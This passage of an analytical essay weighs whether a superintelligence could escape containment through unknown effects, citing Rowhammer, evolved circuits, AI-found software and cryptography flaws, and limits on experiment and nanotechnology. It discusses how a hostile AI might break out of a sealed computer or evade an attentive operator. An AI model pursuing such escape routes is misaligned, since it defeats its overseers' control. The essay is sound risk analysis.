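| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

The theorem rules out one of the four cases, but not the last, which is Rowhammer. Checking the proof therefore justifies as much confidence in the program as in the hardware assumption, but no more. Before 2014 most programmers would probably have called that assumption certain, if they had thought about it at all, but it was false for 110 of the 129 modules that Mutlu's group tested.

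A better proof could allow for the effect. Suppose a row can withstand N openings of its neighbours between refreshes. If the memory counts how often each row opens and always refreshes the neighbours before the count reaches N, the conclusion about row 51 follows again. A new industry standard called PRAC specifies this kind of counting, and Google, which helped to develop it, expects future memory to support it. But the new proof also assumes that N is correct and that nothing except frequent opening disturbs a row.

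N has to be measured, and it has fallen as cells have shrunk. In 2023 Mutlu's group described a second effect, RowPress, in which keeping a row open for a long time also disturbs the rows next to it, so counting openings alone would miss some of the danger. Physicists' understanding of the cells is incomplete too. In *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance*, Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2025) compared simulations of the physics with tests on 96 DDR4 chips and found that the results didn't match. One explanation they suggest is that the simulations leave out a major cause of the errors. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026), which came out more than a year later, was still an attempt to close this gap.

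A proof is still useful because it rules out every attack that works within the model, including any that exploits an ordinary programming mistake that could have led to a write in row 51. However good a superintelligence was at logic, it would have to find a false assumption to get around a valid proof. A proof about real hardware depends on a long list of assumptions, so there would be many to test.

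### Circuits that nobody designed

In two experiments, a simple automatic search with no built-in knowledge of physics or any other subject found physical effects that the experimenters had not planned for.

Adrian Thompson carried out the earlier experiment in 1996. He wanted a circuit that could tell a low tone (1,000 cycles a second) from a high one (10,000), using 100 cells in the corner of a reconfigurable chip. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, and the circuit had no clock, so it had no obvious way to measure anything as slow as a tone. Many people thought such a circuit was impossible.

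Thompson began with 50 random designs, each a string of 1,800 bits that set up the cells. A computer loaded each design onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored how differently it responded to the two. It kept the best design and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering the better designs. It did this for 5,000 generations:

50 designs × 5,000 generations × 5 seconds = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.

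After about 4,100 generations the circuit separated the tones perfectly. Thompson then held cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, but when he held them constant the circuit got worse, and in one case it nearly stopped working. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. A designer using the normal rules would have treated those cells as irrelevant.

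The circuit was efficient but delicate. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best design to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

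*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an automated search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. The search could use ten transistors but none of the capacitors that normally control the timing. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. To give the search somewhere to start, the scoring system also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Some other circuits earned this reward without oscillating steadily. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial.

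Other circuits relied on things that nobody regarded as part of the experiment. Some worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, and some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a search in a computer simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because experimenters simulate only the effects they think will matter. When they simulated the successful oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

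These experiments show that a search can find an omitted effect without intelligence if it has a real device, a way of scoring results and a great many attempts. A superintelligence could certainly run such a search, and could probably choose its attempts much better. But the search succeeded because it tested the physical chip, and an AI that had only the designers' description of the chip would have lacked the crucial information.

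### From these cases to superintelligence

Rowhammer is a real example of what Yudkowsky calls strong uncontainability. In 2010 a security expert could have read every line of a Rowhammer program and seen only a program that kept reading its own memory. Most experts would have approved it, because they did not know the physical fact that made it dangerous. This is better evidence than the story of the tenth-century observer and the air conditioner, because modern specialists would have missed the danger in a machine their own industry had built.

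It is harder to say how common such effects are. People remember the power light because it is surprising, and researchers seldom publish papers about odd ideas that failed. A few of the results do include the number of devices tested. Rowhammer was found in 110 of 129 modules, and in 15 of 15 a decade later, so the weakness was widespread. Researchers also reported a failure on cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7, though it may be temporary. These figures measure how many devices share one known effect, but not how many unknown effects remain. They also come from computing, so they are little evidence about whether biology or human psychology contains similar weaknesses.

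All of these discoveries depended on experiments. Mutlu's group knew that reading flash memory could disturb nearby data, and wondered whether ordinary memory had the same problem. Nassi's group had previously recovered speech from the light of a power LED, and took the idea of using a rolling shutter from other researchers. Both groups used knowledge of related effects to guess where to look, then tested the guess. An AI that had read the whole literature might produce good guesses much faster than people do.

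How quickly an AI could test possible weaknesses depends on what it has access to. An AI that can run programs has a processor and memory to experiment on, and each trial may take a fraction of a second. The usual objection that experiments are slow is therefore weak when the target is the AI's own computer, though it is stronger when the AI needs special equipment, as researchers did to study the defences in DDR5 memory. Failed trials can also crash a machine or leave errors in its logs, so an attentive operator might notice them.

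Each attack also has a limited effect. The power light reveals a key, Rowhammer can give control of a computer, and the memory radio sends a short message to somebody nearby. A hostile AI could use these to get out of confinement or gain access to more machines, but it would still have to defeat humanity after that. The cases support the premise that unknown routes exist much more strongly than the premise that an AI could find one and carry out a whole plan before anyone stopped it. They are most relevant to the view that a sealed computer, or a proof about its software, would be enough to contain a superintelligence.

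Sceptics can fairly point out that every one of these attacks led to countermeasures, but some worked much better than others. Updated software stops both published power-light attacks, while Mutlu wrote nine years after his group's first paper that nobody had yet found an efficient and completely secure solution to Rowhammer. This is partly because some countermeasures cover more attacks than others. Black tape over the light blocks any attack that needs to see it, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas target row refresh stopped only the patterns of memory use that its designers had anticipated.

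## What AI systems have found that people had missed

Human researchers found Rowhammer and the power-light attack. If greater ability tends to uncover routes of attack that people miss, today's AIs should already be finding some. In 2026 they did find many weaknesses that people had overlooked. Most were familiar kinds of mistake that a person could have found with enough time. A few contradicted what experts had believed, and these matter more to Yudkowsky's argument because he predicts that AIs will surprise experts as well as work faster than they do.

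### Familiar mistakes in well-known programs

In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber reported a serious flaw that an OpenAI model had found in WordPress, a program that runs hundreds of millions of websites. According to CyberInsider, the model discovered that a stranger could slip commands into a site's database, then worked out how to use this to take control of the whole site. The work took a little over ten hours and used about $25 worth of a $200 subscription. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* notes that the flaw was in WordPress itself, whereas most are in add-ons. WordPress released a fix on 17 July, and attackers have since used the flaw.

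Slipping commands into a database is one of the oldest tricks in hacking, one that human testers routinely look for. The model found a case they had missed in one of the most closely examined programs on the web. The full attack worked only on the two latest release series, so the mistake was probably fairly new.

*MAD Bugs*, by the security firm Calif, describes a much older flaw, which had existed for 21 years in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Calif found it by pairing AI models with human experts. The flaw was in a function that Calif calls "a literal vulnerability factory", so people had known for years that the function was a good place to look.

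AIs also produce a lot of false alarms. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and closed 106 reports that were mistaken, duplicates or not reproducible. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) explains that AI has made reports much easier to write, and that ruling out a false one takes as long as confirming a real one. These figures don't measure AI's error rate, because people and older testing tools sent some of the reports, and some of the duplicates described real flaws. The team uses AI to check and sort the reports, but a person decides every case and writes or reviews every repair.

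### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on someone else's web server. Both flaws arose when PHP had to abandon a request halfway through, for instance because it had run out of memory. PHP could then keep faulty records of what its memory contained, which an attacker could exploit.

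The flaws in PHP had been there for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* by the security journalist Whittaker (2026). The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer noticed signs of one of them in 2024, while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. The developers suspected that an attack might be possible, but nobody could find a practical one. They drafted several repairs, each with drawbacks such as breaking existing programs. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so the work stopped and restarted for months.

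Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP on 30 July 2026, and one of its researchers reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz did so on 24 August. The Foundation then made the repair its top priority, and its staff eventually worked on it around the clock, including weekends.

The Foundation had scanned PHP earlier in the year with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, then the leading model for security work, but it credits the August reports with making the full danger clear. The earlier scan seems to have missed or underestimated the danger, so a clean result from a very good AI does not prove that a program is safe.

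While preparing the fixes, the developers warned the largest web hosts early so they could protect themselves first. The flaws' identification numbers began circulating online on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the project published its fixes the next day. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

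The attacks that followed were less widespread than many people had feared. The security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful ones by 29 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Another firm, Dream, described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group against firewalls, the devices that guard the entrance to a network. The attackers chose 240 targets from about 19,000 firewalls and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of these they only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government.

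Dream found signs that the group had used AI, including Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The firewalls were made by Palo Alto Networks, which confirmed attacks on a small number of customers, according to Jones (2026), *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*. To gain full control, the group had to adapt its attack to these firewalls and combine it with a second flaw, in Linux.

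By the end of October nobody had broken into a WordPress site this way, although more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*). Whittaker thinks the early warnings to large hosts worked, and that the world was also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

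OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Amazon detected an attempted attack four days before the public announcement (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). The two claims are compatible because the attempt came two months after the flaws were first reported to PHP. According to Whittaker, skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

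### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. NIST, the US standards institute, was evaluating HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Experts had spent two years looking for weaknesses in it.

Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, tells what happened next. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, had found a hidden symmetry in the mathematics of the scheme. For the smallest test version, this reduced the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to about 2^38:

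2^64 ÷ 2^38 = 2^26, or about 67 million times less work.

That took the attack from impractical to a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

The scheme worked as its designers intended but was easier to break than they had thought, whereas the WordPress flaw was a programming mistake. NIST evaluates schemes before adopting them to find such problems, so the discovery harmed nobody and probably kept people from relying on a weak scheme.

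### Cheaper attacks on RSA

RSA is a much older system. Each of its public keys contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product into the two primes can work out the private key. Longer keys make factoring harder.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that one makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes keys easier to factor, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. For more than a decade, experts had been telling people to stop using 1,024-bit keys.

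Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports two results that are useful to a patient attacker, but neither suddenly breaks RSA. One forgery takes four billion queries. If a device answered a thousand queries a second, that would take about 46 days, and its owner might well notice. The researchers also cut computing costs by a factor of 3.5. If computing halves in price every two years, an attacker could get the same saving by waiting about three and a half years.

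In September the engineer Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. The adapted software factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days, using about 30 years of processor time, equivalent to about 1,100 processors running at once (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Claude improved the software for a known method but did not find a new weakness.

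The most serious warning, which came in December, is also the hardest to judge. Associated Press' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (2026) reported that unreleased models from the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption. The US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) quotes US agencies as saying that the findings affect "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no method and saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

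The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks "cracked" is the wrong word, but he expects present systems to stay secure for less time than people had thought. He sees the episode as an example of how AI will work things out in ways nobody anticipated. He may be right, though outsiders cannot tell how surprising the methods are until somebody publishes them. Post-quantum schemes, the recommended remedy, are also uncertain because people have had less time to study them. HAWK was one such scheme, although NIST had not adopted it.

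### Searching in the wrong place

Another discovery concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the traffic on the internet. Each of several standard curves is generated from a long "seed" number. The NSA supplied these seeds without explanation for a US standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

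People who tried to trace the seeds for the ECDSA curves relied on an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal version of Claude had found the real source in under half an hour. It was an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

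A generator of this kind always gives the same numbers if it starts from the same time. If the clock counts whole seconds, ten years contain only about 315 million starting times, and a computer can try them all quickly. Anyone who thought to try this could have found the answer, but people had trusted a misleading clue. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that an agent need not be cleverer than people to surprise them, because it can search where they do not. The discovery also made the curves look safer, because a seed taken from the clock makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible.

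### From 2 to 1.9992

The clearest case of an overturned assumption has almost no practical effect. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Trying every group of three in a list of *n* numbers takes about *n*^3 steps, and a well-known shortcut takes about *n*^2. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 2, even slightly. A similar hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 3 for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network.

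Nobody had proved either hypothesis, but computer scientists believed both because decades of attempts to find faster methods had failed. They also based other results on these hypotheses. A typical theorem is that if the 3SUM hypothesis is true, some other problem has no fast solution either.

In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The running-time exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

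Each hypothesis ruled out any improvement in the exponent, so even a tiny improvement was enough to refute it. Theorems that began "if the 3SUM hypothesis is true" are still valid, but they no longer give a reason to think the other problems are hard. The same is true of the proof about row 51 of the memory, which is valid but relied on a hardware assumption that turned out to be false.

The saving in work, however, is only

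*n*^2 ÷ *n*^1.9992 = *n*^0.0008.

For a list of a billion numbers, this comes to a factor of about 1.017, or less than 2 per cent. To halve the work, the list would need 2^1250 numbers, or about 10^376, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. The formula also leaves out fixed overheads, which could easily outweigh such a small gain on any list a real computer can hold. The encryption of ordinary messages doesn't depend on these problems either. Computers could already solve them, and the dispute was only about how fast they could do it.

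Better methods of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) may follow. The number of steps required grows as a power of the matrix's size. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and others have since reduced it to about 2.37, but the later methods are too cumbersome to be practical on real computers.

The result supports Yudkowsky's view of which limits to trust. These limits were based on people not having found a method, and an AI then found one. A weaker prediction, that nobody would find a much faster method, would still be correct so far.

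### How many of the weaknesses were new?

| Finding | What the AI contributed |
|---|---|
| WordPress | A flaw of a known kind |
| 21-year-old PHP flaw | A flaw of a known kind, in a function already notorious for them |
| PHP2Shell | A working attack on a fault that developers had suspected |
| RSA-896 | Faster software for a known method |
| 1,024-bit RSA | Cheaper versions of what seem to be known kinds of attack |
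| HAWK | A new fact that broke one scheme |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | A new method that refuted two general assumptions |
| December's encryption findings | Unknown, because the methods are unpublished |

Of the seven findings whose nature is public, five used a known kind of weakness and two depended on a mathematical fact that nobody had known. This count is rough, since someone could reasonably group the PHP flaws together or call DeepMind's forgery method new. Unlike Rowhammer, none of the seven used a previously unknown physical effect.

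People could also understand the two new results once they saw them. HAWK's designers confirmed the symmetry, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood the proof well enough to improve it. The results are therefore good evidence that AIs can be uncontainable in Yudkowsky's ordinary sense, where people could still check the plan, but not that they can be uncontainable in his strong sense.

The findings of 2026 count against the sceptical idea that stronger AIs might search mature systems and find nothing new. But the tasks had answers that were easy to check, such as a working attack or a valid proof, and AI companies have more reason to announce successes than failures. The findings are therefore a poor guide to how often such searches succeed, or to how AIs would do against people trying to stop them.

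### Proofs for 123 libraries

The same ability can help defenders. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem. Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). A computer can check every step of the proofs. In some cases Claude found bugs and had to repair them before it could prove anything.

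People have long been able to write such proofs, but doing so took a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the small central part of an operating system, took 20 person-years. At that rate, a few dozen projects of similar size would occupy a hundred experts for years, though most of the 123 libraries were probably easier.

One of the new proofs covers a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Each part of that sentence limits the guarantee:

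- "Single-threaded" programs do one thing at a time, so the proof does not cover faults that occur when several tasks interfere with one another.
- The proof is about test programs, and a real program might use the library in ways that the tests do not.
- It excludes memory errors but not other mistakes.
- It covers inputs only up to a certain size.

Within those limits, the guarantee is much stronger than ordinary testing could give, because it covers every input, not just the ones somebody thought to try. Memory errors are also a very common cause of serious flaws, including PHP2Shell. But a proof that rules them out would not have caught the WordPress flaw, which let a stranger's commands reach the database without any memory error. No proof about software alone rules out a hardware effect like Rowhammer.

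### When both sides have the tools

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 50. If the two searches are independent, defenders will have found about half of the flaws attackers found and can repair those, leaving attackers with about 25. If both sides use similar AIs, they may tend to find the same flaws. With 45 in common, attackers would have only 5 left.

The PHP case suggests that AI-aided searches can overlap a lot. The underlying fault was more than a decade old when three organisations reported it within two weeks. The searches were not fully independent, since Calif's audit was part of an OpenAI programme. But if the pattern is common, a defender who repairs whatever the best available AI finds will remove many of the flaws that an attacker's AI would have found.

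Defenders have other advantages. They can search a program for flaws before they release it, and companies can give them the strongest models first. OpenAI restricts its most capable security system, Daybreak Red, to approved defenders. An attacker also needs more than a flaw. For example, PHP2Shell alone did not give the group that attacked the firewalls full control.

The attackers' main advantage is time. PHP's maintainers needed 71 days from Calif's report to release a fix, while the campaign against the firewalls was under way two or three days after the release. Publishing a fix reveals where the flaw was, so anyone who has not installed the fix is in more danger than before. Owners of millions of systems have to install it, and some of those systems are old devices that nobody maintains.

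AI has sped up the search for vulnerabilities far more than the work of repairing them. Whittaker notes that reports to the PHP Foundation are increasing while the number of PHP contributors stays about the same. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations change slowly. Here that helps attackers, who can exploit a flaw while an organisation is still agreeing on a repair.

For now, AI probably favours attackers when software is old, widely installed and slowly updated by its owners, and defenders when one organisation controls the program and can repair every copy in a day. The balance could shift further towards defenders if they use AI to prove new programs correct or to remove old flaws faster than people write new ones.

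All this assumes that the two sides have similar tools. A superintelligence would by definition search better than its opponents' AIs, unless they had a superintelligence too. If the defenders' AI found 50 of the 100 flaws and the attacker's found 95, including all of those 50, the attacker would still have 45 flaws to use after the defenders had repaired every flaw they knew about.

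## How far reasoning can replace experiment

An AI that looks for flaws in software can test a guess in a fraction of a second. Someone developing a new material or a new kind of machine may have to wait days for a crystal to grow, or months for a part to arrive. Much of the disagreement over unfamiliar technology is about whether a superintelligence could avoid this wait. If it could discover and use new physical effects mostly by thinking, it might have technology nobody recognised before people knew it was trying to develop any. Having to wait for laboratory results would give people more time and a better chance of noticing.

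### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes ten years: nine of thinking and one of experiments that can't be sped up. A mind that thinks ten times as fast would do the thinking in 0.9 years and finish the project in 1.9, about five times as fast overall. A mind that thinks ten thousand times as fast would need only about eight hours for the thinking, but the project would still take about a year. Because the experiments take 10 per cent of the original time, even infinitely fast thought could speed up the project no more than tenfold.

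In general, if a fraction *f* of the time is unavoidable and thinking becomes *s* times faster,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*),

which gets closer to 1 ÷ *f* as *s* grows. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. If half the time is unavoidable, the limit is a factor of two, and if 1 per cent is, it is a hundred. The sceptic's argument therefore depends on a number that varies enormously between subjects. Pure mathematics needs almost no experiments, whereas a trial of a drug's effects over five years takes at least five years.

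Yudkowsky and Soares accept that speeding up one part of a task saves time only on that part. A page of their online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip only to an hour and twelve minutes. But they dispute that the hour of shopping, which stands for the time experiments take, is fixed.

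### Thinking that saves experiments

They argue that a mind with plenty of time to think can use some of that time to find ways to run fewer or quicker experiments. Sometimes the answer is already in old data. The AI system AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories used to spend months or years working out one at a time. But it learned from well over a hundred thousand shapes that laboratories had found during the previous fifty years.

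A researcher can also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority result of 51 independent tests is right more than 99 per cent of the time, and a large laboratory could run them all on the same day. This fails if the tests share a fault. For example, 51 trials on cells in a dish will all be wrong in the same way if the cells behave differently inside a body.

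Clever design can get more information out of each test. Suppose one of 1,000 components is faulty, and a test can tell whether a batch contains it. Testing the components one at a time could take 999 tests. But if each component has a different ten-digit binary number, ten batches are enough. The first batch holds every component whose first digit is 1, the second holds those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the faulty component's number, and the tests can all run at the same time. Several faulty components would make the results harder to untangle, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast thinker to do it with little effort.

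They also suggest building faster instruments, or skipping the test by making a device that works whichever of the likely theories is true. But faster instruments take time to build. A device that allows for ten possible answers to one question may be practical, but ten questions with two possible answers each give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. The designer can cover them all only if a separate adjustable part can handle each question.

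If such methods cut the invented project's year of experiments to a tenth, the greatest possible speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 times, and the ten-year project could take as little as about five weeks. The methods help least when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If something has to grow for a week in each round, thirty rounds take thirty weeks, however many laboratories there are. A better mind might need only five rounds, but it would still wait five weeks unless it found something that grew faster.

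People already adapt when experiments are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers constantly try things out because it costs them almost nothing, while engineers who build space probes plan for years and fit general-purpose instruments that they can use to test later ideas. This is good evidence that thought and experiment can partly replace each other, but it gives less reason to expect that replacing experiment with thought saves time, since space probes take a long time to build.

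### General relativity

Einstein's theory of gravity is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of reasoning ahead of experiment. They write that no one tested the theory on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919. In their view, the delay held up no real progress, because careful thinkers could already see that the theory was right. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

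Yudkowsky and Soares's dates are slightly misleading. Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse that tested it. Their eight years is roughly the time between the eclipse and 1911, when he published an estimate of how far the Sun would bend starlight that was half the correct value. By 1915 he had corrected it through more thought, without any new measurement of starlight, which supports their argument better than their own account does. It is also a warning, because even Einstein relied for four years on a wrong number that a good eclipse photograph could have exposed.

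Einstein could do without new experiments partly because other people had already done the slow work of observation. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, which is roughly a hundredth of a degree, and astronomers needed generations of careful observation to establish this.

In *LLMs can't jump*, the Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) uses the same example to argue that today's language models have no way to make the leap to new premises. He agrees that Einstein had very little data, and concludes that nobody could have reached relativity by finding statistical patterns. He thinks language models are good at patterns and increasingly good at proofs, but suggests that the leap might require models that can simulate a physical world. If he is right, relativity shows how far a mind can get on scarce data, but not that AIs built by today's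 methods could do the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Global Positioning System satellites as a case of building for two theories at once, saying that the satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. Engineers actually gave an early test satellite, launched in 1977, a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about twenty days, watched the clock gain about 38 microseconds a day, very nearly as the theory predicted, and then switched it on. The switch saved them a second launch, but they still ran the experiment.

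### The Human Genome Project

The supplement's example of people noticing and removing bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project. It was expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget.

The Human Genome Project finished in thirteen years rather than fifteen, a speed-up of only about 15 per cent, which is weak evidence against a tenfold limit. The fall in the cost of reading DNA is a better argument. Reading one person's genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and not much more than $1,000 fifteen years later. The new machines that made this possible came largely from ingenuity, and a faster-thinking civilisation would presumably have had the ideas sooner.

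But reading DNA is unusually easy to speed up, because it consists of the same small measurement repeated billions of times, and many machines can share the work. Finding out what a gene does in a growing animal is harder to speed up, because researchers have to wait for the animal to grow. Biologists were still working out what genes do twenty years after the project ended.

### Machines the size of molecules

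The technology people most often call science fiction in this argument is the microscopic factory that copies itself. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such factories exist. Some algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and double their numbers in less than a day. Like every living cell, they contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions. With different instructions, much the same machines build fruit flies and porcupines.

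The If Anyone Builds It page on nanotechnology argues that an engineer could improve on algae, even though evolution has had billions of years to perfect them. An engineer can change several parts at once, whereas evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself before it can spread. Suppose an improvement needs five genes together and each is present in 10 per cent of a population. Only 0.1^5, or one animal in 100,000, will have all five, so evolution has almost no chance to favour the combination.

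The giraffe has a nerve from its brain to its throat that runs down its neck, round an artery near the heart and back up, a detour of about fifteen feet. The route was direct in fish, and no single small change would have shortened it as necks grew. Proteins have a similar history. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. This weakness helps proteins evolve because small mutations then tend to cause small changes, but a designer with a plan would not need it.

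These are good arguments that machines better than algae are possible. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed, on paper, an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work, but think something like it probably could.

Algae can copy themselves, but that doesn't show how long it would take people to build a machine that does the same. People had always watched birds fly, yet inventors spent centuries failing to copy them. Algae themselves came from billions of years of trial and error across the whole planet. Once the first machine worked, doubling every day would produce about a trillion copies in forty days, but that speed would not shorten the time needed to build the first one.

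Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" is that a superintelligence could manage it, because they see the problem as mostly one of thinking and do not expect the testing to take very long. They add that the case in their book doesn't depend on this guess.

### Two carbon atoms on a diamond

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for tiny self-copying machines made of diamond-like material. The phrase is not a scientific term, but some scientists have tried to build such machines as part of a real research programme. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), a response to Yudkowsky by a pseudonymous computational physicist, investigates how that research went.

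Mechanosynthesis would push atoms into place one by one with a tiny tool, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes substances and lets their molecules collide at random. In the early 2000s Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to develop it. The group's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the goal as a machine, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that would turn simple raw materials such as natural gas into large, atomically precise products. The group hoped to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and to see nanofactories on sale by 2030.

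The work began with placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale the tool has to form a chemical bond with its load and then break it, whereas a bricklayer can hold a brick by friction and let go. titotal compares the tool's job to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall, and ripping your hand away. The group's calculations showed that the carbon would readily attach to the surface, but that pulling it off again with the tool took less energy than leaving it behind. In simulations, one version of the tool failed four times out of five and another failed every time. Two tools would also fuse if their loaded tips met.

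A later paper reported a more advanced simulation in which the better tool succeeded every time. titotal, who does such calculations professionally, found this hard to believe. When two simulations of the same step give success rates of 20 and 100 per cent, an experiment is needed to find the real rate.

Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had earlier criticized the idea. After ten months the team had a few blurred images of a diamond surface and gave up on diamond. The microscope's tip kept losing its fine point against such a hard material, and the team had to move it to a piece of metal, restore it and move it back. Without clear images, nobody could tell whether the atoms had been placed. The team then turned to silicon, which was easier, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch.

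The years of calculation about diamond had not revealed this problem, and titotal thinks only a specialist could have predicted it. Based on the state of the field in 2023, titotal guessed that such nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts' forecasts had a poor record. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

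Other critics raise more general problems. *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that a microscopic machine can't keep one part much hotter than another, which rules out some ordinary manufacturing methods, and that a machine made of rare materials would soon run short of them, as algae often run short of iron. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) had replied to an earlier critic that several such difficulties were well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers". They may be right, but solving such challenges would still take time.

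Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, pointed out in reply to titotal that the failure of one small, underfunded project is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. He asked whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years, and guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5 per cent chance that it would be made of diamond-like material.

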